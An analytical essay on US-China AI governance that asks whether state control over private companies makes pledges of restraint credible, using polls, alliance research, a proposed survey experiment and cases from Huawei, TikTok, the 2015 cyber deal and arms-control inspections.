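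People can also rate capability and trust separately. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports on a 2026 poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the consultancy Public First. Clear majorities in 11 countries thought China was ahead of the United States in AI, but respondents did not trust China to the same degree. If China is ahead, its control over AI companies should worry them more than it would if those companies were behind.

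Edmund Cheng (2026) found that messages about a technological threat to the nation significantly reduced positive feelings toward a foreign AI system among respondents in the home country. In another experiment, Cheng kept an AI model's performance the same but attributed the model to the home country, a rival power or an international open-source project. This separates the effect of a model's origin from that of its quality, which ordinary polls cannot do, but it doesn't isolate the effect of state control, because respondents may associate the rival's label with a hostile government, a careless company or simply a foreigner.

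*Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026) surveyed DeepSeek users in China about a more everyday kind of trust, in the product's professionalism and reliability. A person can trust a chatbot to write good code but doubt that its maker would refuse the army's requests or that the maker's government would keep a treaty.

### What hawks and doves learn from the same display

A government that wants to reassure a rival may send a costly signal, meaning an action that a government with worse intentions would be unwilling to take. Stopping a profitable training run is one example. In 2020 Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun published experiments on how people interpret such signals. They argue that how costly a signal seems depends partly on the observer, because people accept information that fits their beliefs and doubt information that does not. Hawks,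 who expect other states to be hostile, and doves, who expect cooperation to work, can therefore draw different conclusions from the same action.

An American dove and an American hawk could disagree about an AI company even if they interpreted a signal of state control identically. Suppose Beijing halts a training run at DeepSeek, and both raise their estimate of Beijing's control by the same amount. If the dove trusts Beijing more than the companies to hold back, and the hawk trusts it less, a pledge of restraint becomes more credible to the dove and less credible to the hawk. If the hawk also suspects that Beijing staged the halt, he raises his estimate of its control by less, so the pledge loses less credibility with him.

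A government loses almost nothing by denying that it controls a company, so a hawk has no reason to believe the denial. A court ruling against the government is more convincing because the government has lost something, but the ruling may also persuade a dove that the government can't enforce its promises. The government can't address the hawk and the dove separately, and both may sit on the committee that advises the president.

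Committees may also be harder to persuade than individuals. In a large experiment on how people assess an adversary's resolve, meaning its willingness to fight or bear costs, Kertzer and co-authors found that groups began with higher estimates than individuals and changed them less when they received new information. If groups judge state control the same way, Washington's view of Chinese companies may depend more on what officials first learned about the National Intelligence Law than on anything Beijing does now. But the experiment tested judgments of resolve rather than state control, and its participants had less expertise and less at stake than a national security staff.

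### Do democracies keep their commitments better?

Courts, elections and independent companies limit what an American president can do to AI companies. Scholars of military alliances have long disputed whether such limits also make a democracy's promises more reliable. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Brett Ashley Leeds found that states honor their alliance commitments in war about 75 percent of the time. Non-democracies and major powers were more likely to break them, as were states whose power or political institutions had changed since they signed. On this evidence, an American pledge deserves more trust than a Chinese one, but both countries are major powers and so more likely to break their commitments.

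Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004) instead found that democracies are less reliable allies, based on whether states actually intervened to help their allies. They argue that this is partly because elections bring new majorities to power, which may not want to keep the old majority's promises. Trump's reversal of Biden's AI policy is the same kind of problem.

In *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously*, Gibler and Nieman found no difference between democracies and other regimes in keeping alliances after accounting for how states develop. The conditions that produce democracies may also make alliances easier to keep. Gibler and Nieman also found that alliances formed during conflicts were especially unreliable, so an AI agreement that Washington and Beijing signed hurriedly after a serious incident may deserve caution.

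Democracies may also look reliable because they promise less. *Careful Commitments*, a study of alliances signed between 1815 and 2003, finds that democracies tend to prefer pacts that require only consultation, and to put explicit limits on their duty to fight. Washington would follow this pattern if it offered Beijing only what it can already deliver, such as notice of a dangerous release. Beijing could believe that more easily than a promise to cap training, but would gain less from it.

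Even a reliable ally may not be able to reassure the people it has promised to defend. After Russia invaded Ukraine, President Biden pledged to defend "every inch of NATO territory". Nieman and Gibler point out that Poland nevertheless increased its military budget by 60 percent and asked to host American nuclear weapons. Poles may have believed Biden and still wanted protection in case his promise failed.

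Many scholars thought that democratic leaders make more convincing threats because voters punish those who back down. Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, found few successful democratic threats in the data behind this claim. In data designed to measure the outcomes of threats, democracies' threats succeeded no more often than those of other states. If voters don't reliably make a president's threats more effective, there is little reason to assume they make his promises about AI more credible.

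However, a threat's success is an imperfect measure of whether its target believed it. A government may believe a threat and still refuse because giving in would be worse. Governments also choose when to make threats and when to resist them, so the recorded cases are not a random sample. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser, 2026) argues that scholars on both sides of the debate over nuclear threats have neglected this kind of selection.

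Alliances are also only a proxy for pledges of restraint. An ally promises to act, usually with its own army, and everyone can see whether it does. A pledge about AI is a promise between rivals that private companies will not do something, and a violation could stay secret for months. The alliance record is therefore mainly evidence about governments' good faith. Suppose Beijing took Leeds's 75 percent as the probability that Washington wants to keep its promise. If perceived control were 0.3 and the companies' own restraint were 0.2, the pledge's credibility would still be only about 0.37 (0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.2). Most of the doubt would come from the companies, which the alliance studies do not cover.

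### An experiment on both halves at once

A two-by-two experiment could test the dilemma. American respondents would read that Washington and Beijing have promised to limit their companies' models that can attack computer networks. Half would read that Beijing recently ordered a Chinese company to stop a training run and the company obeyed, while the other half would read that the company ignored the order without consequences. Independently of this split, half would read that Chinese companies must give their models to the military on request, and half would read that companies have refused such requests and kept operating. Everyone would then estimate the chance that China's promise will hold for five years and the chance that Chinese AI will harm the United States in that time.

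With the same invented beliefs as before and each power set to 0.9 or 0.3, the model with separate powers to restrain and to conscript predicts the following answers.

| | Companies must serve the military | Companies can refuse the military |
|---|---|---|
| **Company obeyed the order to stop** | Credibility 0.65, threat 0.37 | Credibility 0.65, threat 0.13 |
| **Company ignored the order to stop** | Credibility 0.35, threat 0.43 | Credibility 0.35, threat 0.19 |

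The story about the military should change only perceived threat. If it also reduced credibility, respondents would be judging Beijing as simply good or bad, and the dilemma would be rarer than the model implies. The story about the training run should increase credibility and slightly reduce perceived threat. If it increased perceived threat instead, respondents would be treating any obedience as a sign of conscription, regardless of what they had read about the military.

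Another group should read only that the company stopped, then estimate how likely Chinese companies are to serve the military. Comparing their answers with those of people who read nothing about the company would show how much power to conscript companies people infer from the state's power to restrain them, and whether that amount exceeds the model's threshold of a quarter.

Researchers would also need to ask respondents, perhaps a week earlier, how much they trust Beijing's intentions and how cautious they think Chinese companies are, since the model's predictions depend on both. If hawks and doves react in opposite ways, their reactions could cancel out in the overall average, and researchers might wrongly conclude that state control has no effect.

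The smallest predicted effect is the 0.06 fall in threat when the company obeys. If individual answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, detecting this effect with 80 percent probability at the 5 percent significance level takes about 785 respondents. But one news story is unlikely to move a reader's estimate of Beijing's power from 0.3 to 0.9. If it moved the estimate half as far, the effect would fall to 0.03 and the experiment would need about 3,140 respondents. Testing whether hawks and doves differ would take more respondents still.

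A sample of the public would not show how officials react. Former officials could answer the same questions, some alone and some in small groups, to test whether deliberation makes people slower to change their minds.

The reverse experiment, in which Chinese respondents judge Washington's control over OpenAI, would be harder to run. For the 2015 takeover survey, the researchers could not get legal approval to ask Chinese respondents about foreign rivalries or national security and had to remove those parts. If the respondents in Edmund Cheng's work were Chinese, some such questions may now be possible. Researchers could avoid the problem by setting the story in an unnamed country, but respondents would then lack the prior beliefs about its government that the model's predictions depend on.

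## Earlier pledges that depended on control of private companies

Researchers have not yet run that experiment, but governments have faced versions of the dilemma outside AI. In five cases, a government or company made or considered a promise that depended on what private companies would do, and a suspicious government had to decide how much to trust the promise.

### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

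In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage, such as hacking the other government's ministries and weapons programs. The governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations and to review their responses in talks twice a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

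The pledge's wording required Beijing to control its own hackers but not every criminal in China. When a reporter asked what assurance the presidents could give American businesses, Obama (2015), in *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, replied that Xi had told him he could not guarantee the behavior of 1.3 billion people. Obama accepted this, since he could not answer for every American either. He wanted Xi to show that the Chinese state did not sponsor theft and that it acted when it learned of private theft.

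Nine months later the American security company FireEye published the best public evidence of what had happened, *Redline Drawn* (2016). It covers 262 break-ins since early 2013, 182 of them at American organizations, by 72 groups that apparently worked from China or for Chinese interests. The number of break-ins under way fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that American security executives and government advisers had concluded that Beijing appeared to be keeping its word.

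However, the fall in Chinese break-ins began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. In May 2014 the Justice Department had indicted five Chinese army officers for commercial hacking. John Carlin, who oversaw such cases at the department, cited the indictment when discussing the decline, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*. Shortly before Xi's visit, newspapers also reported that Obama was preparing sanctions. Break-ins dropped again in the weeks before the visit, and FireEye suspected that Beijing might have arranged this to avoid embarrassment.

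FireEye's other explanation matters more for the dilemma. Xi had been bringing the military's hackers under central command and punishing officials who used state resources for their own ends. At the end of 2015 he put cyber operations into a new branch of the armed forces, the Strategic Support Force. FireEye expected these reforms to reduce unauthorized hacking and to integrate authorized hacking more closely with military operations. By 2016 it saw fewer break-ins but called the threat "more focused, calculated". If FireEye was right, the reforms increased both the power to restrain and the power to conscript in the model, because they made it easier for Beijing to keep a promise about trade secrets and also made it better at spying on governments and armies.

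FireEye found soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals among the hackers, and doubted that the state directed all 72 groups to the same degree. Thirteen groups kept breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement. Some looked for navigation technology, which has both military and commercial uses. An American official who caught such a group could not easily tell whether Beijing had ordered the theft or whether the theft broke the promise.

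American officials later decided that China had broken the 2015 agreement on cyber theft. In November 2017 prosecutors charged three men from Boyusec, a security company in Guangzhou, with hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and the navigation company Trimble. The thefts from Trimble took place between December 2015 and March 2016, after the agreement. The indictment did not accuse the Chinese state of ordering them, though private researchers had linked Boyusec to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. In 2018 the US Trade Representative found that cyber theft had continued, and Rob Joyce, a senior National Security Agency official, said that China was violating the agreement. That December prosecutors charged two more men, who had worked for a company in Tianjin and, according to the indictment, with the ministry's local bureau.

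The Trump administration was defending new tariffs on China at the time, so it had a motive to find violations. But Britain also publicly blamed the ministry for the second group's hacking. If the charges are accurate, Beijing had enough control to use private contractors for theft and mainly lacked good faith. In that case, the agreement is evidence that control does not make a promise credible when the government does not want to keep it.

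### Huawei's offer not to spy

In May 2019 Washington was pressing its allies to keep the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei out of their new 5G networks. Huawei's chairman, Liang Hua, told reporters in London that the company would sign "no-spy agreements" with governments, including Britain's. He also denied that any Chinese law required companies to collect foreign intelligence or install back doors (Sandle, 2019, *Huawei willing to sign 'no-spy' pacts with governments*). In March, China's premier, Li Keqiang, had said that Beijing had never asked companies to spy on other countries and never would.

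Critics replied that China's 2017 intelligence law could force Huawei to break a promise not to spy, as CircleID's *Huawei Says They Are Willing to Sign No-Spy Agreements With Governments* (2019) notes. Huawei could promise not to spy on its own initiative, but foreigners mainly feared that Beijing would order it to. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had said he would refuse such an order. But Article 7 of the law gives a company no clear ground for refusing, and it also imposes secrecy, so Huawei's customers might never have learned whether the company had kept its promise.

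The model shows why the offer was worth so little. If a British official puts Beijing's powers to restrain and to conscript Huawei both at 0.9, with hostile use at 0.4 and private danger at 0.1 as before, the threat is 0.37. If Huawei convinced her that it would never spy unless ordered to, private danger would fall to zero, but the threat only to 0.36. If Li convinced her that Beijing was half as likely to give the order, the threat would fall to 0.19.

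A credible promise from the state was therefore more valuable. Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, had said in February that she wanted assurances that Huawei would not simply hand data to the Chinese state. On the day of Liang's offer, the German government saw no sign that China itself was proposing a no-spy agreement. Governments rarely make such promises. After Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, Germany sought a no-spy agreement from the United States, an ally, and failed to get one. Li's assurance was only a statement at a press conference, with no inspections or penalties to enforce it.

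The offer did not change the US position. Churchill and Gan quote a State Department official who still regarded Huawei as a security risk, and the day after the offer the Commerce Department announced restrictions on sales of American technology to the company. Britain's response was harder to predict because British officials could already check Huawei's products. Since 2010 a center in Banbury, funded by Huawei and supervised by British officials, had examined the company's software. In 2019 the officials overseeing the center reported serious flaws, which they blamed on poor engineering rather than Chinese state interference. In January 2020 Britain allowed Huawei a limited role in 5G.

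Six months later Britain banned new purchases of Huawei's 5G equipment and ordered operators to remove what they had by 2027. The government's main stated reason was that American sanctions would force Huawei to use unfamiliar chips that British experts could not vouch for, so this reversal is weak evidence about Huawei's promise. The reaction in Washington and Berlin is better evidence, and it supports the threat half of the dilemma. A company's own restraint does little to reassure foreigners who believe the state can conscript it.

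### TikTok and Project Texas

TikTok offered much more than a promise. American officials feared that Beijing would use the app, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, to collect data on Americans or influence what they saw. In 2021 and 2022 ByteDance negotiated with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks. ByteDance's plan became known as Project Texas, after the home state of its partner, the cloud company Oracle.

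TikTok set up a separate American subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, in July 2022. Under TikTok's plan, the subsidiary would control access to Americans' data and decide which posts to remove. TikTok would nominate the subsidiary's board, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States would review the nominees, and the board would report to the committee and not to ByteDance, according to Lawfare. Oracle would store the data and inspect TikTok's source code. The government would be able to order TikTok to shut down in the United States if the company ran code that Oracle had not reviewed or broke the rules on protected data.

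TikTok spent $1.5 billion putting some of this in place without waiting for an agreement, according to The Daily Upside's *TikTok's US Data Safeguards Are a $1.5 Billion Money Pit*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. The separation was incomplete because ByteDance would still write the code, including the recommendation algorithm that chooses each user's videos, and could still receive public posts and some other data.

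The pledge would hold only if ByteDance made its staff follow the rules and Beijing could not make them break the rules. American officials doubted both. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out their reasons in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024). Officials said the government could not monitor compliance closely enough to deter cheating, and they did not trust ByteDance to comply in good faith. They predicted that the American subsidiary's staff would not resist ByteDance's demands, even demands they knew came from Beijing. They pointed out that a Communist Party committee inside ByteDance had at least 138 members in 2022, including senior managers. They also thought Beijing could exert influence through TikTok's commercial features even if someone could check every line of code.

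The U.S. government admitted that it had no specific intelligence showing that Beijing had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. It relied instead on evidence that ByteDance had censored content in other countries at Beijing's request, and the court found it striking that TikTok never squarely denied this. TikTok also argued that a sale was impossible because the American app was so closely integrated with ByteDance, and the court took this as evidence that the separation was inadequate.

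Congress passed a law in April 2024 that banned TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on January 17, 2025. The court relied only on the danger to Americans' data and did not decide whether fear of manipulated content would have been enough. TikTok had argued that Beijing was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways to spy. The justices answered that Congress could reasonably infer that Beijing might use ByteDance to get the data, even if it had never done so. Beijing's perceived control over ByteDance was therefore enough to uphold the law, without proof that Beijing had used that control.

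TikTok went offline briefly that weekend, but Donald Trump repeatedly postponed the ban while he sought a buyer. The sale closed in January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX together hold 45 percent of a new American company. Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors hold nearly a third, and ByteDance keeps just under 20 percent, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). The new company protects user data, reviews the code and decides which content to remove, while TikTok's existing companies keep the advertising and shopping businesses.

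Gordon (2026), in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, points out that the arrangement looks much like Project Texas apart from the ownership. ByteDance keeps the algorithm, and the new company may adapt and retrain it on American data. An outright sale of the algorithm would have needed Beijing's approval. According to Trivium China (2026), TikTok's chief executive told staff that ByteDance would license the algorithm for a fee. Yet the 2024 law allows a sale only if the sale rules out any cooperation with ByteDance on running a recommendation algorithm. The president decides whether a sale qualifies, so an administration that wanted a deal could accept one that its predecessor would have refused.

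Months before the TikTok sale closed, Bloomberg Government's *Oracle's Role in TikTok Security Panned as Rerun of Flawed Plan* (2025) reported criticism that Oracle's role repeated a flawed plan. Markey (2026), in *Letter to Oracle on TikTok USDS*, asked whether the safeguards were "meaningful or merely cosmetic". Masnick, Bode and Gellis, in *Bytedance stories*, report with some scorn that government lawyers nevertheless concluded in July 2026 that officials could use the app on government devices again, despite an earlier law against it. TikTok backed out of a congressional session at which its American security chief was due to speak. Its representatives are now due to appear before the House Select Committee on China on December 15, according to Kommersant's *The Information* (2026).

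Majority American ownership has probably reduced Beijing's power to conscript TikTok's American operation, because managers who answer to American shareholders have less reason to obey ByteDance. Beijing's power over ByteDance and the engineers who write the algorithm has not fallen. Washington's tolerance changed more than Beijing's control did, so a rival state's interpretation of a pledge can evidently depend on who governs that state.

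The Internet Governance Project had objected to Project Texas for a different reason, arguing that it would put a private platform under a company that the US government controlled. Days after the sale, users accused TikTok of suppressing criticism of Trump, and California's governor ordered an investigation. The new company blamed a power failure at a data center. Whether or not the accusation was true, a remedy that reduces one government's control over a company can increase another's.

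### Inspectors in chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, shows that a promise can bind private companies without relying on trust. Its members promise never to make or use chemical weapons and must pass laws that bind everyone under their jurisdiction. Governments had good reason to include industry, because Germany's dye companies produced much of the poison gas of the First World War and many ordinary products still share ingredients with weapons. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ballpoint pen ink and mustard gas.

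Companies that make or use listed chemicals above set amounts report them to their governments, which pass the declarations on to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Its inspectors visit a selection of the plants to look for signs that a plant has made something other than what it declared. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, they carried out about 240 industry inspections a year.

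Chemical companies feared that inspectors would steal their recipes, so the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention adopted rules called managed access, which let inspectors check a plant's compliance without learning how it makes its products. A plant may cover equipment, switch off computers, let inspectors choose rooms at random instead of seeing all of them, and limit laboratory tests to whether listed chemicals are present. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not hiding a violation. American and European chemical manufacturers helped design the system, and the main American trade association lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty.

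The Chemical Weapons Convention requires governments to have only narrow control over private companies. A government must be able to make a company file declarations and admit inspectors. American law lets inspectors seek a warrant when a company refuses to admit them, so even a government with strong courts and independent companies can keep the pledge. The treaty requires this power to restrain companies but forbids governments to conscript them for chemical weapons work.

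Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention have limits. The American law that implements the treaty allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and bars samples from leaving the country. Any member may demand a surprise inspection of a suspicious site in another country, but none did so in the treaty's first quarter-century. The gravest violations came from governments. Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. In 2017 Russia announced that it had destroyed its declared stockpile, and the next year Britain accused it of poisoning Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a nerve agent. Routine visits to commercial plants would probably not have caught either case.

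Even so, managed access is the best counterexample to the dilemma. Governments became better able to hold companies to a promise, and there is little sign that rival governments found those companies more threatening as a result.

### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention has no such inspectors, and the Soviet Union was able to hide a weapons program inside Biopreparat. In 1995 the convention's members began to negotiate a protocol that would add inspectors. By the spring of 2001 the chairman of the talks had a draft that would require companies and laboratories with certain equipment to file declarations. Inspectors would visit sites, some chosen at random, and members could request an investigation of a suspected violation.

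The American delegation rejected the draft that July, after more than six years of talks. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the draft would not catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Pharmaceutical companies had lobbied against routine visits. A chemical company's secrets often lie in how it runs a process, but a drug company may spend years developing a single strain of microbe that someone could steal by taking a few cells. Pfizer had also disliked the visits Russian officials made to its plants in 1994 under an arrangement between the United States, Britain and Russia.

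The draft included managed access. British trial inspections in the 1990s had suggested that this could protect commercial secrets in biology too, but nobody had tested it across the whole industry. Mahley's doubt about detection was the stronger argument, because a laboratory can grow a dangerous microbe from a tiny sample and clean its tanks within hours, and much of the equipment is the same for vaccines and weapons. Government secrecy also played a part. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory and a model of a Soviet germ bomb, projects that officials described as defensive research. Inspectors might have asked about them.

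Congress could have made drug companies such as Pfizer admit inspectors, as it had already done with chemical companies. But the government decided that the benefits of the checks did not justify the burden on its companies and its own laboratories. In Putnam's terms, the protocol failed domestic ratification before it reached the Senate, because domestic interests were strong enough to make the government withdraw.

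Other governments still have to judge American good faith without inspections, as Washington must judge theirs. A biological weapons program can be hidden in a private company, so governments have some reason to suspect each other's drug industries. The case supports the credibility half of the dilemma, because a government unwilling to burden its companies gave up a way to make its promises believable. It offers less support for the threat half, because the delegates in Geneva argued mostly about detection and secrecy, not about how firmly Washington controlled drug companies such as Pfizer.

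### What the cases have in common

| Case | Promise | Control it needed | How the rival read it | What happened | Bearing on the dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial hacking, 2015 | The US and Chinese governments would not steal trade secrets for business | Over state hackers and contractors | Washington was hopeful in 2016 and accused China of cheating by 2018 | Theft fell before the deal and later continued | Control without good faith is not enough |
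| Huawei, 2019 | The company would not spy, and Beijing would not ask it to | Enough independence to refuse Beijing | Washington thought the company could not refuse | Restrictions in the US and later Britain | Supports the threat half |
| TikTok, 2022–2026 | ByteDance would separate American data and submit its code to review | Over its own staff, with none left to Beijing | Washington did not trust ByteDance to comply | Congress forced a sale, but ByteDance kept the algorithm | Supports the threat half, but tolerance varies with politics |
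| Chemical weapons, since 1997 | Members would bind and open private industry | Laws, declarations and access to plants | Members could rely on inspections | Routine inspections work, but some governments cheated | An escape, where inspectors can check |
| Biological weapons, 2001 | Members would have declared sites and admitted inspectors | Laws and access to laboratories | Washington thought the checks would miss cheats | No protocol | Weak support for the credibility half |

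The table suggests that inspection matters more than control. Only the arrangement with routine inspections clearly lasted, and in the two cases where a Chinese company offered assurances, Americans doubted that anyone could check them. Today's AI companies resemble ByteDance more than a chemical plant in this respect, because much of what inspectors would need to check is code that its owner can change overnight.

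But five hand-picked cases cannot establish this as a general rule. Even in a random sample, a rule that holds only 55 percent of the time would hold in all five cases about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). These cases are also famous, and pledges usually become famous because they cause a dispute, so the sample probably underrepresents companies that quietly satisfied a foreign government.

In 1981 Japan promised the United States that its carmakers would ship no more than 1.68 million cars there a year. Japan's trade ministry divided the quota among the companies, which kept to it. The promise was credible because the Japanese state had influence over industry and American customs officers could count the cars. Americans complained that this influence made competition unfair, but Japan was an ally and they did not see its carmakers as a military threat. Adding this omitted case and a few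 like it might lead readers to conclude that state control makes pledges credible without alarming other countries.

The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of control. Huawei sold equipment and TikTok ran a platform, Britain and the United States had different interests, and the chemical treaty covered more than a hundred countries while the hacking agreement covered two. The outcome might have been different for TikTok under another president, and for Huawei without the sanctions. A fair test would collect every pledge of this kind over several decades, including the uneventful ones. Researchers would score each government's level of control without knowing how its pledge turned out.

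The chemical weapons inspections are only one case, but they show that a government can hold private companies to a promise without making the companies look like weapons, at least where an inspector can test for what is banned.

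## What the United States and China have pledged on AI since 2024

The United States and China have no AI treaty that provides for inspectors, and neither has promised the other that it will limit what its companies build. Since 2024 the two governments have issued a few short statements, mostly about their own conduct. Companies in both countries have separately made voluntary promises about safety.

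### From Geneva to Washington

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 that their officials should discuss AI. The officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, and published no joint statement. That November, at a summit in Lima, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and that both countries should develop military AI prudently. *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster's CCTV News, describes the agreement the same way.

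The promise required little of Washington. The Pentagon had already committed in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keeping a human "in the loop", and in May 2024 an American arms control official, Paul Dean, had invited China and Russia to say the same. Neither government can inspect the other's nuclear command system, but no company could break the promise, because soldiers operate the weapons. In the model, the promise's credibility depends on good faith alone.

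In May 2026 Donald Trump visited Beijing, and the two leaders agreed to hold government talks on AI. American officials also described a plan for a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. CCTV News's summary of the meeting mentions the talks but not the protocol.

A serious protocol of this kind would require more state control over companies than any other promise on the list. Companies would have to protect their models' weights from theft, check who their customers were, and stop publishing the weights of dangerous models. Beijing would have to impose the publishing rule on Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, whose businesses depend on free downloads. Still, this control should alarm a rival less than the control needed for any other promise, because it addresses danger from private actors.

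The protocol did not appear in the AI agreement that followed Xi's visit to Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts. In the White House version, the governments "established" a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next exchange "by November 2026". In the Chinese version, they agreed to establish a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange "in November 2026". In both texts, they also agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. The governments separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

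Officials have left the incident channel almost undefined. The White House did not explain what would count as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), although American negotiators had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) reports that the two sides had not settled who decides whether a threat is that serious, and that Beijing did not want Washington to set the threshold alone. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told Chinese state television in the autumn that he understood the channel was already running. That seems premature, because EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in mid-November the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

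### The November session and the statement on military AI

It is unclear whether the dialogue session due in November took place. On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met on November 19, but on November 24 the Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026) still described the next session as scheduled for November and mentioned no result.

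The leaders' conversation may have replaced the session, or officials may have met quietly. The two sides could also treat a conversation on the sidelines of another meeting as the second dialogue, which the American text would allow. There is a precedent, since China's Commerce Ministry counts an exchange during the September trade talks as the first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Neither government appears to have published an agreed testing standard, a definition of an incident or a date for the next session.

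Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first applied the promise to "any military decisions", but later in the interview he narrowed it, saying that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. A drone that picks its own target during a battle would break the first version but perhaps not the second.

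Compared with the Lima statement, the promise covers far more weapons but requires less, since a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. It also rests largely on a television interview. Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, but this was a wish about AI in general rather than a rule for armies (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Trump told NBC that he and Xi favored minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI*, 2026). By November 28, neither side had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

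The word "involved" guarantees little, as an incident in the spring of 2026 shows. CNN revealed in September that an American intelligence analyst had used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The resulting report wrongly described the ship as carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it unsound. Humans were involved throughout, including in the steps that went wrong. Huxiu infers that the story prompted the incident channel, because CNN published it two days before the September trade talks. But by Rudd's account the governments had agreed on a channel in principle in May, so the story can at most have sped up their work on it.

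The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons bears on this promise. If Washington tells Beijing that humans will stay involved, no supplier can now hold it to that, but none can stop it from keeping its word either. The control over vendors that worries Chinese analysts therefore makes this promise slightly easier to keep, if Washington means it.

### What the companies promised

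Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and one Chinese developer, Zhipu. Each company promised to decide which risks would be intolerable and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its own thresholds, and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in the process.

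Only the companies themselves and people who read their frameworks check whether these promises are kept. By late 2025, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had counted 12 companies with published frameworks, none of them Chinese. The promise to stop has also proved easy to revise because each company sets its own thresholds and can change them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

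In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organized by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models in tests before release, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can do. They did not promise to stop at any threshold. The alliance cannot fine companies, but its secretariat belongs to a research academy under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. American observers therefore can't easily tell whether the companies signed by choice or in obedience to the state.

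In the model, companies' own restraint adds most to the credibility of a government's pledge when the government is thought to have little control over them. Suppose safety commitments raised that restraint from 0.2 to 0.3. A government's pledge of restraint would become 0.07 more credible if perceived control were 0.3, but only 0.01 more credible if it were 0.9. Companies' voluntary promises should therefore add more to Washington's credibility than to Beijing's, provided that foreigners believe them.

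### How much control each promise needs

| Promise | Control over companies it needs | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans control nuclear use (November 2024) | None | Nobody |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits (September 2026) | None | Each side can see whether the other attends |
| Humans involved in military AI decisions (November 2026) | Little, through military contracts | Nobody |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | None from governments, but the companies must restrain themselves | The companies, and readers of their frameworks |
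| Chinese company commitments (December 2024) | None formally | The companies and a state-linked alliance |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | Enough to learn quickly what went wrong | Nobody |
| Protocol on non-state actors (planned, May 2026) | A great deal, over security, customers and releases | Not settled |

The promises that the governments have confirmed in public are mostly at the top of the table, and the one that would need the most control never went beyond a plan. The dilemma predicts this pattern, because a government that doubts its control over companies, or does not want to show that control, would rather make promises about its own soldiers.

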